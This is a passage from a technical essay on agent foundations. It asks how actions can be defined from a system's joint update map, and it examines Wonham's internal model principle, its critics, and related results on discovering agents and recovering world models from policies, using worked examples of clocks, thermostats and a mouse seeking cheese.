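so c and c′ are equivalent. Every such readout therefore makes at least the distinctions that r* makes, and r* is the coarsest of them. Looking one step ahead is enough. Any later effect of c runs either through the environment's next state, which the definition compares, or through the agent's next state, in which case it belongs to a later action.

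We can construct an agent and an environment from the map α. Let the actions be the classes [c], let the environment return its old state e as the observation, and let the agent update by α_C(c, e). Coupling these two machines gives back α, so every joint update map on C × E is the coupled system of some agent and some environment. This agent and environment may differ from the original pair. Virgo and colleagues choose the sets of actions and observations before coupling the machines, and this construction doesn't recover those sets. For instance, the reconstructed thermostat receives the room's previous temperature in degrees instead of the reading "cold" or "warm".

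*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) uses the same equivalence. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts, a set of environment states and an outcome for each pair, so we can write it as a table with a row for each act and a column for each environment state. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as the same act and keep only one of them. They also remove duplicate columns. If the rows are agent states and the entries are the environment's next states, the remaining rows are the effective actions. The interpretation differs, because the agent in a frame can freely choose its row, whereas α determines the next agent state.

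### Actions that merge or go missing

Some actions change only what the agent sees. Suppose a robot can request a picture of either the left or the right half of a room. Neither request changes the environment's state, so the two count as one effective action. The difference between them appears only in the robot's next state, where it looks like a difference in how the robot processes information.

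Whether actions merge also depends on how finely we describe the environment. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver can take a highway or an equally fast country road with a better view. The two routes count as one action if the outcomes include only the arrival time, but as two if they also include the view.

An action that no agent state produces, such as the heater's unused "high" setting, has no row in the table. The table also doesn't determine how the agent would couple to a different environment. Suppose a room warms only when it receives "on" or 2. One thermostat sends it "off" or "on", and another sends its counter value. Both have the same joint update map and the same two effective actions. In a second room, a fan also starts whenever the signal is 1, so the thermostat that sends its counter value has three effective actions there.

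The number of effective actions and the strength of their influence also do not show whether the agent uses them well. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) construct controllers that transmit the same information, yet one succeeds at its task and the other fails.

### Two clocks

So far we have assumed we know the whole map. Usually we know it only for the states the system visits, which is sometimes too little to determine even the number of effective actions.

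Take two clocks that each have three positions, 0, 1 and 2, and return to 0 after 2. The left clock is the agent, with position c, and the right clock is the environment, with position e. Consider two arrangements, with addition modulo 3:

- independent: (c, e) ↦ (c + 1, e + 1);
- driven: (c, e) ↦ (c + 1, c + 1).

In the driven arrangement, the left clock sets the right one. The table gives the right clock's next position.

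| Left clock | Independent, e = 0 | e = 1 | e = 2 | Driven, e = 0 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the independent arrangement, all three rows are the same, so the left clock's position makes no difference and the clock has one effective action. In the driven arrangement, the rows are all different, so the left clock has three effective actions.

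If the clocks start in the same position, both arrangements cycle through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). We can't tell from a record of aligned clocks, however long, whether the left clock drives the right one. The record covers only three of the nine pairs. Even if we assume that the left clock always advances by one, the right clock could move to any of its three positions from each of the other six pairs, so 3⁶ = 729 maps fit the data. Critics of the abstract internal model principle use a pair of clocks to make a similar point about modelling.

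We can discover that two agent states have different effects only if we see both with the same environment state. This never happens with aligned clocks, because each position of the right clock occurs with only one position of the left. In the thermostat's four-step cycle, it happens at 19 degrees. The room cools from there when m = 1 and warms when m = 2, so those two counter values differ in effect. But m = 0 occurs only at 20 degrees, where no other value occurs, so we can't tell from the cycle whether the room cools there because m = 0 or because it cools at 20 degrees whatever m is. A regulator that works well makes this problem worse, since it keeps the system within a small set of states.

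We can make the missing comparison by moving a hand. Starting from (0, 0), we move one hand to position 1, and the next table gives the pair one step later. The table also adds an arrangement in which the right clock drives the left, and one in which a hidden master clock, also starting at 0, sets both.

| Arrangement | After moving the left hand | After moving the right hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
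| Independent | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Left drives right | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Right drives left | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Hidden master drives both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Moving the left clock's hand is enough to tell the two original arrangements apart. It doesn't distinguish the last two, because in both of them the left clock returns to its old schedule. To tell those apart, we also have to move the right clock's hand.

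Moving a clock hand is an intervention on a state rather than on an action. Someone who has the complete map doesn't need to move the hand, because α(1, 0) gives the answer. Intervening on the state is a way to learn the map's values at states the system doesn't reach by itself.

LuValle and colleagues make such interventions systematically in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed local rule. They designate some cells as the agent and the rest as its environment, flip one cell, and count how many cells across the boundary later differ from an undisturbed run. To measure what the agent retains internally, they hold the environment's cells at their undisturbed values in a separate run, so that an effect can't leave the agent and come back.

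Comparing paired runs is more complicated when the environment is random. Suppose c is 0 or 1, and the environment's next state is c if a fair coin lands heads and 1 − c if it lands tails. For any given toss, changing c changes the next state. But the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever c is, so LuValle and colleagues assign this channel no information. If we define effective actions for random systems by comparing probabilities, c provides only one effective action, but it provides two if we count the coin's position as part of the environment's state.

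### Where the boundary comes from

The definition of effective actions begins with C × E, and changing this division can change the answer. In the driven arrangement, we can replace the right clock's position by the gap d = e − c. The pair (c, d) identifies the same nine states as (c, e), and the map becomes

(c, d) ↦ (c + 1, 0).

The gap closes for every value of c, so the left clock now has one effective action instead of three, although neither clock has changed. An engineer who models a room by how far its temperature is from a thermostat's moving set point makes the same kind of choice.

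None of the approaches above derives the boundary from the map. Garrabrant and colleagues describe each frame as one way of dividing up the world, and LuValle and colleagues make the boundary part of the experiment's specification. Biehl and Polani define actions relative to a set of patterns that count as entities, which the modeller can choose largely independently. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) also starts from a set of entities, and it presents its definition as the first to apply to individuals inside systems of this kind. Choosing the entities therefore removes the apparent conflict between fixed dynamics and action, but the dynamics don't determine that choice.

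### Inferring actions from recordings

Machine learning researchers face a practical version of the problem when they have videos of behaviour but not the commands that produced it. A common approach, *latent action learning*, is to find a compact code that can be combined with the present observation to predict the next one. The code resembles an effective action, since it should contain only what affects what happens next.

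*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) argues that the code recovers the true actions if there are no distractors, because the actions are then the best predictors of change. If there is a distractor, such as a passer-by moving through the picture, the code may describe that, and the paper concludes that the method needs some labelled actions. Even a good code doesn't show which real action each code stands for. The method that *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) analyses uses a small labelled set to match them.

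Differences in how people act can sometimes show whether actions matter without an experiment. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) assumes that who is acting affects the next observation only through the chosen action. Suppose one demonstrator controls the robot in the charging example by tossing a fair coin, and another chooses "go" only 20% of the time. If the controls work, the robot changes rooms in 50% of the first demonstrator's steps and 20% of the second's. If the controls are broken, it changes rooms in 50% of the steps for both. Recordings from only one of the demonstrators would not show whether the actions matter.

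### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe has an effect, but it is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Its decision D is to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its new position X matches the decision with probability p = 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese. The table gives the chance of cheese for these values and three others.

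| p | q | Chance after choosing right | Chance after choosing left | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

An adaptive mouse switches sides when p or q changes, if it can learn of the change. The test therefore needs six variables, which are D, X, U and a *mechanism* for each that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese. Pushing the mouse to the left in one trial sets D without changing the mouse's decision rule, whereas changing the floor's slipperiness in every trial sets a mechanism and gives the mouse a chance to respond.

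Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and check whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, check whether it remains when W no longer affects anything further on, and disappears when V no longer affects anything. If both hold, mark the arrow as *terminal*.
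3. Label V a decision and W a utility whenever a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's.

The arrow from the cheese distribution to the decision rule is terminal. It passes the first check because U affects no later variables, and the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the cheese if its choice no longer affected its position. The arrow from the floor to the decision rule isn't terminal, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U a utility, and treats X as only a means to U.

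Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities under several assumptions. For example, agents must choose optimally after every change of mechanism and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. These are strong requirements for a real system. The procedure also relies on experimental data rather than passive recordings.

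Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what we include in the system. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement. They draw the same distinction between a reinforcement learning policy that no longer changes and that policy together with the training process that produced it.

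The procedure still partly works when the action is left out of the model. According to Kenton and colleagues, if a decision is missing but its immediate effects are present, the procedure labels those effects as decisions instead. Without D, it would label the mouse's new position as the decision.

### One map or many

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, a mouse that learns eventually goes right in every trial, just like a mouse that always goes right whatever happens. A model of a single trial after that point has the same probabilities for both mice, including for what happens when someone pushes them left. Only the learner is an agent by this definition, so no test that uses this model alone could classify both mice correctly.

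This gap differs from the one in the clock example, where moving the hand means evaluating the same map at another state. Changing the ice replaces the map itself. To test for adaptation, we need a family of maps, one for each setting of the mechanisms, and we check how the agent's policy varies across the family. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses such a family to learn about the environment. One of its algorithms queries an agent's policy under mixtures of two interventions to find the proportion at which the best decision changes. If we varied the ice while keeping q = 0.9, the learning mouse would switch at p = 0.5. The other mouse would never switch, so we could learn nothing about the floor from its choices.

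Someone who favours folding can reply that the map was too small. We could include the slipperiness of the floor in the environment's state and the memory of past trials in the mouse's state. A single joint update map would then show what the mouse learns on each kind of floor, and we could run the test by starting from different states. This works if the map covers floors that the mouse never meets in practice. To run the same test on the thermostat, we would have to include the thermostat's designers in the map.

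We would also have to say which components of the state count as mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) argues that *Discovering Agents* doesn't say what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

MacDermott and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no mechanism variables and comes in degrees. It compares two predictions of a decision, one that assumes the agent pursues a given utility with some level of competence and one that gives every option the same probability. The score is the first prediction's average gain over the second in the log probability of the actual decision, at the competence level that predicts best. With two options, a mouse that can see the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time scores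 −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always goes toward the cheese, it scores the maximum, log 2, or about 0.69.

This measure loses the distinction between the learner and the mouse that always goes right, because both make the uniquely best choice on the icy floor and so score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure describes behaviour only in the circumstances where it was observed. They suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from those that merely fit the observed behaviour.

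The measure still depends on what the agent's actions would do, because the score is zero if the decision can't affect the utility. Suppose the left clock's position is a decision made after seeing the right clock, and the utility is 1 if the right clock advances by one position. In the driven arrangement, the right clock advances by one position only if the left clock matches it, so aligned clocks score log 3 (about 1.10), the maximum for three options. In the independent arrangement, the right clock advances whatever the left one does, so the score is zero. The recordings are identical in both cases, which illustrates why MacDermott and colleagues say their measure can't be computed from observational data alone.

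## A theorem about controllers that mentions no actions

The two clocks also bear on the theorem that raised the question of folding in agent foundations. Wonham proved in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976) that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of the outside world it responds to. He states the idea informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), writing that a good controller incorporates a model of whatever generates the signals it is meant to track. Most formal versions of the principle apply to linear systems or to certain smooth nonlinear ones. The abstract version requires only sets and functions, and none of its functions returns an action.

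### Conditions and proof

Let J be the set of joint states of a controller and everything around it. The theorem uses the joint update map α: J → J and a map γ: J → C that gives the controller's state. (If J = C × E, then γ(c, e) = c.) It also uses a good set G and a non-empty subset R of G. There are four conditions:

- *Invariance*: if x is in R, then so is α(x).
- *Coverage*: every controller state in C occurs in at least one good joint state.
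- *Feedback structure*: if x and x′ are in G and γ(x) = γ(x′), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(x′)).
- *Detectability*: if x and x′ are different states in R, then γ(αⁿ(x)) ≠ γ(αⁿ(x′)) for some n ≥ 0, where αⁿ means applying α n times.

Feedback structure comes from the usual design of a regulator, in which the controller receives only an error signal. While the system is in a good state, the error is zero, so the controller's next state can depend only on its current one. Detectability means that a long enough record of the controller's states determines which state in R the system started from. In other words, no two states in R are behaviourally equivalent when γ is the readout.

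The theorem then makes two claims:

1. There is exactly one function ᾱ: C → C such that ᾱ(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in G.
2. No two states in R have the same controller state.

To define ᾱ(c), take any good state x with γ(x) = c and set ᾱ(c) = γ(α(x)). Coverage guarantees that such an x exists, and feedback structure guarantees that every choice gives the same answer. No other function satisfies the equation. For the second claim, suppose that x and x′ in R have the same controller state. By feedback structure, their successors also have the same controller state, and by invariance those successors are still in R. Repeating the argument shows that the controller states agree at every later step, so x = x′ by detectability.

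While the system stays in R, the controller's state therefore determines the whole joint state, and ᾱ predicts the next one. In the theorem, "model" means only this. The proof is short because the conditions already contain most of the conclusion. Conversely, if no two states in R share a controller state, then detectability holds at n = 0 and feedback structure holds on R. Given invariance, the two conditions together are therefore equivalent to the second claim on R.

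### A regulator that copies the weather

The weather outside a room alternates between mild and cold, and each cold step costs the room one degree. A heater adds one degree in each step when it is on. The controller has two states, 0 and 1, and turns the heater on in state 1. Write e for the weather (0 for mild, 1 for cold), c for the controller's state and p for the room's deviation from its target. The joint update map is:

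- e′ = 1 − e;
- p′ = p + c − e;
- c′ = 1 − c if p = 0, and c′ = c otherwise.

So the controller alternates while the room is on target and pauses when it isn't. In the table, it starts out of phase with the weather.

| Step | Weather | Controller | Heater | Deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cold | 0 | off | 0 |
| 2 | mild | 1 | on | −1 |
| 3 | cold | 1 | on | 0 |
| 4 | mild | 0 | off | 0 |
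| 5 | cold | 1 | on | 0 |

The single error in step 2 synchronizes the controller with the weather, and the room stays on target from then on. Let G be the states with p = 0, and let R contain the two states in which the heater matches the weather. All four conditions hold, with ᾱ(c) = 1 − c, and we can now tell from the controller's state whether it is cold outside.

The heater setting is an action, but the joint update map uses c directly and contains no separate heater signal. A later textbook version by Cai and Wonham begins with a diagram that does include such signals. Faustino's *Distilling the internal model principle part II* quotes a passage in which the environment, the controller and the plant each produce a signal "via suitable output maps". The controller's output map is its readout, which the theorem omits because it keeps only α and γ.

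The diagram also changes how we should read Faustino's complaint that the controller can't influence its environment. The post combines the controller and the plant into one internal system and assumes that the environment evolves by itself. In the example, the heater's effect on the room happens inside that system, and only the weather is outside it. A control engineer wouldn't expect a heater to change the weather. The theorem allows the controller to affect the plant, as it does here, but the problem is that it doesn't require the controller to affect anything.

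### From controller states to controller behaviour

A common motivation for detectability relies on actions. If two joint states lead to the same sequence of controller states, the argument goes, the controller acts the same way from both, so we have no reason to label them differently. On this view, detectability means that we call states different only if the controller eventually behaves differently.

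The first step is valid for a Moore machine, because the action is r(c) and so equal sequences of controller states give equal sequences of actions. It fails for a Mealy machine, such as the one-state thermostat, which is always in the same state but sometimes heats and sometimes doesn't.

The converse fails even for Moore machines. The counting thermostat with the idle parity bit is a counterexample. Its room cycles through 20, 19, 18 and 19 degrees, and the bit can be 0 or 1 when the room is at 20 degrees, so there are two cycles and eight joint states. All eight lead to different sequences of controller states, so they satisfy detectability. But the bit doesn't affect the heater, whose sequence from 20 degrees is always off, off, on, on. With the heater setting as the output, the eight states produce only four different output sequences. Joint states can therefore satisfy detectability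 even when the differences between some of them never affect what the controller does.

The parity bit also affects whether the theorem applies. The table shows the cycle in which the bit is 0 at 20 degrees.

| Room | Counter | Parity bit | Next counter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 19 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without the bit, feedback structure fails. A counter value of 2 leads to 2 when the room is at 18 degrees and to 0 when it is at 19, so the thermostat's next state depends on its reading as well as the counter. With the bit, each of the four joint states has a different controller state. If G and R both consist of these joint states, and C consists of their controller states, every condition holds. The thermostat then contains a model of the room in Wonham's sense, because (2, 0) occurs only at 18 degrees and (2, 1) only at 19.

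The bit has no effect on the heater, so two devices that always act alike can differ in whether they contain an internal model. Rewriting detectability in terms of actions wouldn't fix this, because the four states in the table already lead to four different heater sequences. The bit helps satisfy the feedback structure condition, which is also defined without reference to what the controller does.

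### A driver and a bystander

Now let the left clock be the controller, and let G and R both consist of the three aligned pairs. In both the driven and the independent arrangement, aligned clocks stay aligned, the left clock moves from c to c + 1, and each of its positions occurs with exactly one position of the right clock. The theorem therefore applies to both, with the same ᾱ(c) = c + 1, and its conclusion is the same whether or not the left clock drives the right one.

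When G = R, the conditions concern only what happens to states in R, so the theorem applies whatever happens to the six unaligned pairs. If we enlarge G to all nine pairs and keep R the same, the theorem no longer applies when the right clock drives the left, because outside R the left clock's next position depends on the right clock's position. It still applies to the driver and the bystander, since the left clock follows the same rule in both.

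In the second claim, the one-to-one match that makes the controller a model also makes its influence even harder to see. In the version Faustino presents, each environment state belongs to only one joint state in R, so, as with the aligned clocks, we never see two controller states with the same environment state.

This is why critics who hoped to use the theorem in agent foundations ask for a version with explicit actions. *Distilling the internal model principle part II* works through an example in which a target moves one square to the right around a ring at each step. An agent waits until the target reaches it, then moves along with it. If the ring has three squares and the target starts at 1 and the agent at 0, the target moves to 2 and then to 0, and from then on they travel together. The agent never affects the target, so its choice to wait or move counts as an action only if the environment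 includes the agent's position.

The post also argues that, since ᾱ is unique, the theorem allows only one policy and can't compare good policies with bad ones. This is less convincing, because ᾱ is unique only for a given α, and α already includes the controller, so a different controller gives a different α with its own ᾱ. The obstacle to comparing policies is that G only divides states into good and bad, so a controller that nearly succeeds still counts as a failure.

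### Springs, dogs and rocks

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani argues that the theorem's definition of a model is too permissive. One counterexample is the suspension spring of a bicycle. The environment state is the height of the ground under the front wheel together with the coming change in height. This change halves at each step and becomes zero once it is below 0.1. The controller is the spring, whose length depends on the height, and the good states are those in which the bicycle is level. The theorem applies, but the spring can't simulate the ground without touching it, because it gets all its information from the ground moment by moment. Also, the ground is flat by the time the system is in a good state, so the spring has only an unchanging environment state to copy.

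The same difficulty affects an analogy in *Distilling the internal model principle part II*, which compares the theorem's controller to a dog that understands how a beetle moves and can run to where it will be. A dog that runs to where the beetle is now arrives too late. Suppose the beetle moves one square per step around a ring, and the dog always runs to the square where it sees the beetle. If c is the dog's position and e is the beetle's, the joint update map is (c, e) ↦ (e, e + 1). Once the dog is one square behind, it stays one square behind, and its next position is always c + 1. If we take exactly those states as the good set G, the theorem applies to this dog, even though it only reacts. This is because feedback structure requires that some function of c give the controller's next state within G, not that c cause that state.

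One could add the causal condition that the environment must not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani's rock on the beach meets this condition too. At time 0, either a high wave throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of the water, or a low wave pulls it down to the seabed. After that, the waves alternate between high and low, and the rock stays where it is. The rock's radioactivity changes reliably, so it serves as a clock. The rock's state is a pair (i, j), where i is the clock state and j is the location. The location records the first wave and the clock records the time, so together they determine the present wave.

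To get a one-to-one match, Thobani groups together all the rock's states that go with the same wave:

- "high" contains the beach at even times and the seabed at odd times;
- "low" contains the beach at odd times and the seabed at even times.

These two groups alternate just as the waves do, so the rock contains a model of the waves in the theorem's sense. The construction works for any controller with a clock that never repeats and a component that permanently records the environment's initial state. The thermostat's parity bit works similarly on a small scale, as a clock with two states.

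Thobani argues that no one could use the rock to predict the waves. The clock has infinitely many states, so a list of the states in each group would be infinitely long, and in general there is no shorter way to recognise the groups. This argument is weaker for these particular waves, because someone who can convert the radioactivity into hours needs only the location and whether the hour is even. But the rock itself still doesn't use the match. Thobani concludes that a genuine model should make predictions that an agent can use to guide what it does.

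Requiring an effect on the environment would exclude the rock and the independent clock, but not the thermostat with the parity bit. That thermostat heats its room, even though the bit that completes its model plays no part in the heating. To apply Thobani's standard, we would have to trace how the states that carry the model influence the actions, which requires the readout.

### Real regulators do meet the conditions

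Defenders of the theorem can reply that its conditions describe how working regulators behave. A common design, *integral control*, adds up past errors and acts on the total. Take the reactor from the section on control theory, whose deviation p grows by a fifth at each step, and suppose that a constant disturbance d also pushes on it. With q for the running total and u for the heating or cooling:

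- p′ = 1.2p + u + d;
- q′ = q + p;
- u = −1.2p − 0.25q.

Both eigenvalues of this loop are 0.5, so the deviation tends to 0 and the total tends to 4d. At those values the total stops changing and the action is u = −d, which cancels the disturbance. The theorem's conditions hold if G contains the states with p = 0 and R those with p = 0 and q = 4d. The controller needs the right value of q to produce the right action, so the match between q and d isn't an artefact of labelling here.

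This shows that the conditions hold for useful regulators, but the objection is that they also hold for systems that regulate nothing. Disconnecting the controller distinguishes the two. If u becomes 0, the reactor's deviation immediately moves away from zero unless d is 0. The independent clock has no connection to cut, so the right clock runs as before. Describing this test requires a signal that can be cut and a model of what happens outside R, and the theorem includes neither.

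### A plan that becomes the next state

A later attempt to improve the theorem drops the feedback structure and detectability conditions and adds a second map, δ: J → C. While γ(x) is the controller's present state, δ(x) is its plan, and the only assumption is that the plan becomes the next state:

γ(α(x)) = δ(x).

Suppose someone doesn't know α but can find out what the controller plans in each joint state. They then know that α(x) is one of the states y with γ(y) = δ(x). The proposal treats this restriction on α as the controller's internal model. This is more a definition than a theorem, because there is nothing to prove. It improves on the original by letting the plan depend on the whole joint state, so the controller may respond to its environment.

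The main example has a position p, which is a whole number, and a controller state c, which is −1, 0 or 1. At each step the position changes by c, and the controller tries to bring it to 0. One controller plans to move toward 0 from the new position, or to stop if it is already there. Starting at (3, 0), the pairs (p, c) are (3, −1), (2, −1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), where the system stays. A second controller changes its state only when necessary, so on reaching 0 it keeps moving. It ends up in a loop of four states:

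(0, 1) → (1, −1) → (0, −1) → (−1, 1) → (0, 1).

We can count how many possibilities the second controller's plans rule out. Suppose the system never leaves these four states. Without the controller's plans, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps on them. Each plan is either −1 or 1, and two of the four states have each value, so each plan leaves two possible next states, for a total of 2⁴ = 16 maps. If we also know that no two states lead to the same one, the plans reduce the number of possible maps from 24 to 4.

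In this example, c is effectively an action because it moves the position. But that comes from the choice of α, and the assumption about plans doesn't require it. For any α and γ, we can define δ(x) as γ(α(x)), so every joint system satisfies the assumption. The proposal's author grants that there are no explicit actions, but replies that a controller that doesn't affect the rest of the world always has the same state and so conveys no new information.

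A free-running clock is a counterexample to this. The proposal's first example is a pair of such clocks. In the independent arrangement, the left clock has no effect on the right one, but it changes state at every step. Its plan is c + 1, which narrows the next joint state from nine possibilities to three. If we also know that the clocks are aligned, only (c + 1, c + 1) remains, so we can predict the next joint state exactly from a controller that has no influence. Conversely, a heater that is permanently on has only one state but warms the room at every step. Whether a controller's state changes is therefore a separate question from whether the controller affects anything, which concerns how α's environment component depends on c.

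### Beliefs about the environment

Virgo and colleagues also start with a good set G and a non-empty invariant subset R. They don't assume feedback structure or detectability, and their agent doesn't have to observe its whole environment. But they keep the readout r, the agent's update function u and the environment's function e, which lets them define a model as a set of beliefs that change in the right way.

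A belief here is a set of environment states that the agent considers possible. Suppose that an agent with belief B takes action a and receives observation s. The states that remain possible are

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B}.

An observer assigns a belief ψ(x) to every agent state x. The assignment is consistent if, for every x and s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

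The next belief may contain more states than necessary, so the agent may forget things, but the belief can't exclude a state that is still possible.

The beliefs come from R, by setting ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}. They are consistent because if y is in ψ(x), then (x, y) is in R, so the next pair (x′, y′) is also in R, and y′ is in ψ(x′). The argument also works in reverse, so R is invariant exactly when ψ is consistent. The agent's goal comes from G in the same way, by setting φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}. Since R is inside G, every ψ(x) is inside φ(x), so the agent always believes its goal is currently met. By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator, with the sets G and R, exactly when it has consistent beliefs of this kind and at least one state has a non-empty belief.

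For the plain counting thermostat, R is its four-step cycle, and the beliefs are as follows.

| Counter | Believed temperature | Heater | Possible after "cold" | Possible after "warm" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | off | 19 | none |
| 1 | 19 | off | 18 | none |
| 2 | 18 or 19 | on | 19 | 20 |

In state 2, the thermostat's belief is that the room is at either 18 or 19 degrees, and its next reading determines which. When a cold reading moves it from state 1 to state 2, the only possible temperature is 18, but its new belief also includes 19, so it has lost information. Here the thermostat has a model without the idle bit that Wonham's theorem required, because a belief can be uncertain.

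The explicit action matters less in this theorem than the formulas suggest. The sets ψ(x) depend only on R, and the joint update map alone determines whether R is invariant. The heater and the cooler with the same joint update map therefore have the same beliefs about the temperatures of their rooms. The action matters when the observer interprets an agent as having beliefs about some other environment, which Virgo and colleagues allow. Suppose we interpret the cooler's controller as having the beliefs in the table about the heated room. When we moved this controller to the heated room earlier, state 0 at 20 degrees led to state 0 at 21. The controller would still believe the room is at 20 degrees, so its beliefs are inconsistent with that room, which we can tell only from the readout.

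The theorem covers every good regulator because it allows models to be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it has one fixed belief, that the world is somewhere in R. Virgo and colleagues advise against taking that interpretation seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues rule out suspects, and suggest that models become less trivial as an agent becomes more intertwined with its environment. They leave a precise account of this for later work.

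Changing beliefs aren't enough for such an account. If the left clock runs independently and R contains the aligned pairs, the left clock's belief in state c is that the right clock is at c. This belief is certain, correct and changes at every step, yet the left clock neither affects the right clock nor receives anything from it. But if we keep the environment's function e in the model, we can at least check whether different actions lead to different results, and here they don't.

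### A world model recovered from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a stronger conclusion from a much stronger premise in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) don't change over time, and any state can be reached from any other by some sequence of actions. The agent sees the state, and its policy maps the history so far and a goal to an action.

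A goal can ask for certain states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and they can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". The *depth* n of a goal is the largest number of steps in any of its sequences. The premise is that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The theorem then says that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

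|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.8, the estimate from an agent that is optimal up to depth 33 has an error of at most 0.1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes a depth of 3,201. An agent that achieves half the best possible success rate needs a depth of 65 to get the bound of 0.1. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception, because the error can be large relative to the probability being estimated.

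The proof uses goals that force a choice between two incompatible options. Suppose the command "go" takes a robot out of the charging room with probability 0.8, but we don't know this. We offer the robot two ways to succeed in ten attempts:

- press the left button first, then leave the room at most k times;
- press the right button first, then leave the room more than k times.

For k = 7, the second option succeeds with probability 0.68, so an optimal robot presses the right button. For k = 8, the first succeeds with probability 0.62, so it presses the left one. The robot's choice changes at 8 out of 10, giving an estimate of 0.8. A robot with δ = 0.4 could press either button at k = 8, because the worse option still has just over 60% of the better one's chance. Its choice might then change at 9, giving an estimate of 0.9. More attempts make the estimate finer.

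This procedure's only input is the policy, the part of the agent that Wonham's theorem leaves out. The information comes from how the agent's choices change from goal to goal, so a policy for one goal wouldn't be enough, and neither would a record of one controller in its good states.

Even here, the agent's actions needn't influence the environment's state. A robot with broken controls, as in process B, can still use the two buttons to bet on how often it will move, and to bet well it must have good estimates of the odds. In this theorem, an action can therefore serve as an answer to a question about the environment as well as a way to change it. A free-running clock wouldn't qualify, because its output doesn't depend on the goal and it would therefore often choose the hopeless option.

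The result also partly answers Thobani's complaint that mappings are too easy to construct. For the rock, someone had to learn how the waves behave before choosing how to group the states. Richens and colleagues use one procedure for every agent and environment that satisfies their assumptions, and it needs no information about the environment's probabilities. In their experiments, it recovered accurate models even from agents that badly violated the assumption about competence. But the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent looks anything up in a model when it acts.

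The conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. For example, in a world with two states, an agent that wants to reach the first will prefer an action that succeeds with probability 0.6 to one that succeeds with probability 0.5. It would choose the same action if the probabilities were 0.06 and 0.05, so its choice shows which probability is larger but not how large either is. The main theorem also assumes a deterministic policy and a fully observed environment. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* lists a talk by Santiago Cifuentes on extending the results to stochastic policies and partially observed environments.

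## Where an action ends and a state begins

Critics of the internal model principle ask for a theorem with explicit actions. A simple argument suggests that this is a mistake, because a complete model wouldn't contain any:

1. Every action is a physical event.
2. Every physical event belongs to the state of some system.
3. So a complete model contains only states.

On this view, a separate output is a convenient fiction. A thermostat's "on" signal is a voltage in a wire. That voltage is part of the wire's state, so a model that includes the wire doesn't need a separate variable for the action.

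*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in agent foundations, similarly contrasts an agent that is part of the world it wants to change with someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through a controller and sees it only on a screen. The embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, and its choice of action is another fact about the environment.

### What the argument removes

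The first premise is true of each individual action a physical agent takes. But the actions in a model are usually classes of events. If a heater turns on at any voltage above 3 volts, then "on" covers many different voltages. "Off" may not be an event, since nothing has to happen for a heater to stay off.

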